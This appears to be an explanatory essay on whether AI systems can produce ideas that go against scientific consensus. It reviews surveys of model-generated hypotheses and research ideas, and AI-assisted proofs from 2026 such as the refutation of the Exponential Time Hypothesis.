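In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine. They removed any background that revealed the hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses for the puzzles, as many as each paper had stated. Authors received five of the models' hypotheses for their own paper and rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

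In this study, a null hypothesis is a prediction that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug does not change survival. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. Giving the models web search or the paper's introduction did not close the gap. Base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than instruction-tuned ones, so post-training is probably not the main cause.

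In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, no model proposed one. If all 26 models tried each of these papers independently and proposed nulls at the human rate of 0.8%, regardless of which papers called for them, 81% of the papers would get no null from any model. The observed figure is worse than that, though not by a wide margin.

Bao and colleagues point out that authors draw on experience and preliminary results that no prompt can supply. This can explain why the models missed the particular papers with nulls, but not why they proposed fewer nulls overall. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 0.8% of days could forecast rain on a random 0.8% of days. They would usually pick the wrong days, but they would forecast rain about as often as it falls. The models behaved more like a forecaster who predicts the most likely weather every day and so almost never predicts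 rain.

If researchers adopt these suggestions, future training text may contain even fewer null statements. Bao and colleagues studied 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that the share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing is consistent with AI causing the rise, but abstracts alone are not enough to establish whether it did.

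### Spread in meaning and kinds of idea

The same study measured how varied the hypotheses were, using the spread of their embeddings. Models that answer without first reasoning gave hypotheses that were similar to one another. Reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between the spread of these hypotheses and that of hypotheses by human authors.

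The models' and people's ideas could be equally spread out and still differ, even in kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas by kind. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and for each one collected four to eight earlier studies that its idea had probably grown from. Nine models read the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed a new idea, with a motivation and a method. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then assigned every human and model idea to one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on 150 test papers.

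| | Human ideas | Model ideas, range over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: synthesis or unification | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness over the seven motivations (1 = all equally common) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness over the seven methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The other six motivations make up 87.9% of human ideas but only 36% to 53% of a model's, so together they appear at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 times their human rate. This is a large distortion of common categories, but it gives little evidence about rare ones. For two of the models, the researchers also reduced each idea to a single sentence. The main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the model sentences and 2.35% of the human ones, and "replace" in 0.92% and 9.13%, respectively.

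Some of the difference between the model and human ideas may come from the task. Chen, Zhao and Cohan prompted models to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages answers that connect them. They saw the same preference with other wordings, but every version still started from a few related papers. The human ideas also came from finished papers that had passed review, and were extracted with a prompt specifically about how each paper departed from earlier work.

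Copying does not seem to be the explanation. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared model proposals and human papers from 2026 with the earlier literature that the models could consult, and found that the human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often. According to the study, this does not make the proposals more original than the published work.

The two main studies have conflicting results on reasoning. Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested each model with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning narrowed the range of ideas. With reasoning on, the share of ideas that connected separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is a cleaner comparison than Bao and colleagues', whose reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in other ways, but it covers only two models and different fields.

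Both results could also be right. A model given a puzzle about insomnia might propose linking it to gut bacteria, then to street lighting, then to the price of coffee. The embeddings of these ideas are far apart, so the spread is wide, but all three ideas are of the same kind because each links insomnia to something else. Reasoning might well help a model find more distant things to connect while also making it propose connections more often.

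Neither measure indicates how far an idea departs from consensus. The match Farmer reported between gravitational-wave theory and cosmology would count as connecting two lines of work, and such connections can be quite unorthodox. A null hypothesis about a drug that everyone already doubts would be conventional.

### Raters who prefer familiar ideas

Expert ratings are an imperfect way to identify which ideas are novel and good. Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated hypotheses resembling their own as more feasible and more probable but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them.

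On the nine-point scales, each extra point of probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to pursue a hypothesis, and each extra point of novelty with only 0.12. If a scientist rates one hypothesis three points more novel but three points less probable than another, their expected willingness to pursue it is about 0.6 points lower (3 × 0.12 − 3 × 0.31). When an idea contradicts the rater's beliefs, the loss from low probability will nearly always outweigh the gain from novelty, because the contradiction makes the idea look improbable.

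A hypothesis with a low probability rating may therefore be wrong, or it may be right but far from consensus. The survey can't distinguish these cases because nobody has yet tested most of the hypotheses. The raters also knew that an AI had written the hypotheses. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue them, even at the same quality ratings.

The language models that Bao and colleagues tried as judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, with correlations of 0.35 or less on every scale. They rated almost everything as fairly good and gave higher ratings to models' work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the models' hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36.

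Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, the model's pick matched the scientist's judgment of which hypothesis was more novel 69% of the time. Its average accuracy across fields was above 61%, the rate at which pairs of peer reviewers agree about papers. The model is useful as a filter, but rewarding a generator for probability scores of this kind would be risky, because it would repeat the mechanism by which preference training turns a mild bias toward the familiar into a near-certainty.

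### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A mathematical proof can be checked without regard to how popular its conclusion is. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Better methods reduce the exponent. Reducing it to n/2, for example, doubles the number of variables one can handle in a given time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, which would limit how far the exponent can be reduced.

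Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, described the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power of

n · (log log n) / √(log n)

steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The fraction that multiplies n does the work of c, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be a lower limit. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, it is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, and 0.06 when n is 2 to the power of 65,536.

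The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Therefore only a proof, not running the algorithm, could have given anyone a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

Nobody seems to have polled experts on the hypothesis, but several described what the field thought. About two years before the refutation, Gasarch drafted a post that called the hypothesis "widely believed" because many people had failed to find a faster method and because that was his opinion. He regretted having no theorem to support it. He published the draft after the refutation, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). In *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) told students that such conjectures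 seemed reasonable because fifty years of effort had barely improved on brute force.

Fortnow was more guarded about a stronger version of the hypothesis. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he wrote that one could not be "completely confident" of such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. So the belief was common but not unanimous or dogmatic, and many papers proved results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this problem is hard".

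Two laboratories refuted the exponential time hypothesis within days of each other. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, 2026, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Staff then worked with Claude to make the paper readable. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26.

Both laboratories produced Lean proofs. Lean verifies the steps, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended result. Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found that it does, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs soon afterwards.

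### Multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

The multiplication method children learn takes about n² small multiplications for two n-digit numbers, or a million for 1,000-digit numbers. A feature in Communications of the ACM, *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019), describes how mathematicians reduced this, first to about n^1.58 steps and then, in 1971, to about n · log n · log log n.

The fast methods rely on the fast Fourier transform. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *What AI math is like*, explains the idea with 1234 × 5678. A program writes each number as a list of digits, transforms both lists, multiplies them entry by entry, reverses the transform and carries the tens. This avoids multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For n-digit numbers, the transform takes about log n rounds, and each round processes every entry, which makes n log n look like a natural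 limit.

Experts have regarded n log n steps as a limit on how fast two n-digit numbers can be multiplied. Gidney (2015), in *Things I Can't Solve*, called n log n "conjectured-to-be-optimal" when no known method had reached it. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached it in 2019. Van der Hoeven described the result as setting a kind of mathematical speed limit, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover the Perfect Way to Multiply*.

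OpenAI's algorithm goes very slightly below it. The company published the algorithm on October 6, 2026, along with solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Like the 3-SAT algorithm, it is useless at any practical size because of enormous constant factors, and Buterin notes that a better one is already known.

Checking was uneven across the release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the release's 372 problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Trust in results without a certificate depends on people reading them, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the day after the release that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs.

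### Results for and against expectation

There were other surprises that autumn. Anthropic's models also found slightly faster methods for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Gasarch had called the conjectures that both problems are hard widely believed. OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2.

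| Statement | Prevailing view | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps | true | false |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | true | false: n^1.9992 is enough |
| All shortest routes need about n³ steps | true | false: n^2.9995 is enough |
| Multiplying integers needs about n log n steps | true | false |
| The matrix exponent is 2 | true, though some doubted it | false: it is 9/4 |
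| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | true | true |
| The Riemann hypothesis | true | true |

The proportion of surprises in this list means little because the list consists of famous cases. The first four beliefs all said that no faster method exists, and they rested largely on people having looked and failed. One faster method is enough to refute such a belief, and a system that searches harder than people did is well placed to find it. The matrix result is different because OpenAI had to prove that every method, including those nobody has thought of, takes more than about n² steps.

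A company called Physical Superintelligence used a Claude model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out one possible kind of quantum speed-up. The proof was new, but its conclusion agreed with what people already thought. Aaronson, who co-authored the conjecture, wrote in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026) that most of the field had not expected that speed-up to exist.

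### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a hard result that fits expectations. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and the prime number theorem gives a good estimate of how many there are below any given number. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the true count can be from that estimate. Technically, it states that certain solutions of an equation all lie on one line. People had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions and found every one on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, and many had proved theorems that assumed it.

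Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, that he had found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs the day after the announcement and confirmed that every step was valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

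This proof is probably a greater mathematical achievement than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. No corpus contained it, and any language model would have given it a minute probability, so it is relevant to whether AI can help produce things that nobody has written. But it provides almost no evidence about consensus, because its conclusion is what readers of nearly every textbook would have expected.

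### What a checked refutation is evidence for

The refutations show that a trained system can reach a correct result that contradicts prevailing belief, but only with a way to check proofs and a good deal of computation. Of the four claims about far-from-consensus outputs, the one this most directly counts against, under those conditions, is that such outputs are too improbable to matter.

These results don't show that a single ordinary sample reproduces the tail. Anthropic's model wrote 14 million tokens, enough to try and abandon a very large number of approaches. For the October 6 release, Leech and colleagues estimate an average of very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens per result. OpenAI reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems and counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems posed. A system could achieve these results and still have poor response coverage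 when asked for a metaphor about time.

These results also don't show that imitating human text would have been enough. The laboratories used internal research models, and both companies train their reasoning models with reinforcement learning as well as on text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a correct proof equally whether the statement it proves is popular or unpopular. Nobody has published a comparison in which a base model attempts the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the same budget and checker.

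Going against consensus was also easier here than it would be in most of science. The alternative to a conjecture is its negation, so someone can cover both sides with two requests, one asking a system to try to prove the statement and the other asking it to try to disprove it. The hard part is finding the argument. Einstein, in 1907, had to come up with the equivalence principle without a list of two options that included it. For most of the October results, outsiders can't tell which side the request favoured, because OpenAI released the prompts for only ten.

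The training text also contained useful material. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including a 2024 paper that, according to its title, shows that two open conjectures cannot both be true. One of them is a hardness conjecture in the same family as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Human researchers had therefore already noticed that the accepted view might be inconsistent, so the refutation is only weak evidence against the claim that models are limited to ideas that something in their training text suggests.

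Fortnow still holds a version of that claim. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he did not foresee AI finding proofs by itself and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. But he believes that P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. The October results can't settle this, and AI has already surprised him, which is a reason not to put much weight on his prediction.

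The mathematical results offer little guidance in fields that have no equivalent of Lean to check a model's outputs. A biologist with 10,000 hypotheses from a model can test perhaps a handful. If the biologist chooses them by how likely they seem to be true, as the scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey mostly did, a correct hypothesis that contradicts the field will usually go untested.
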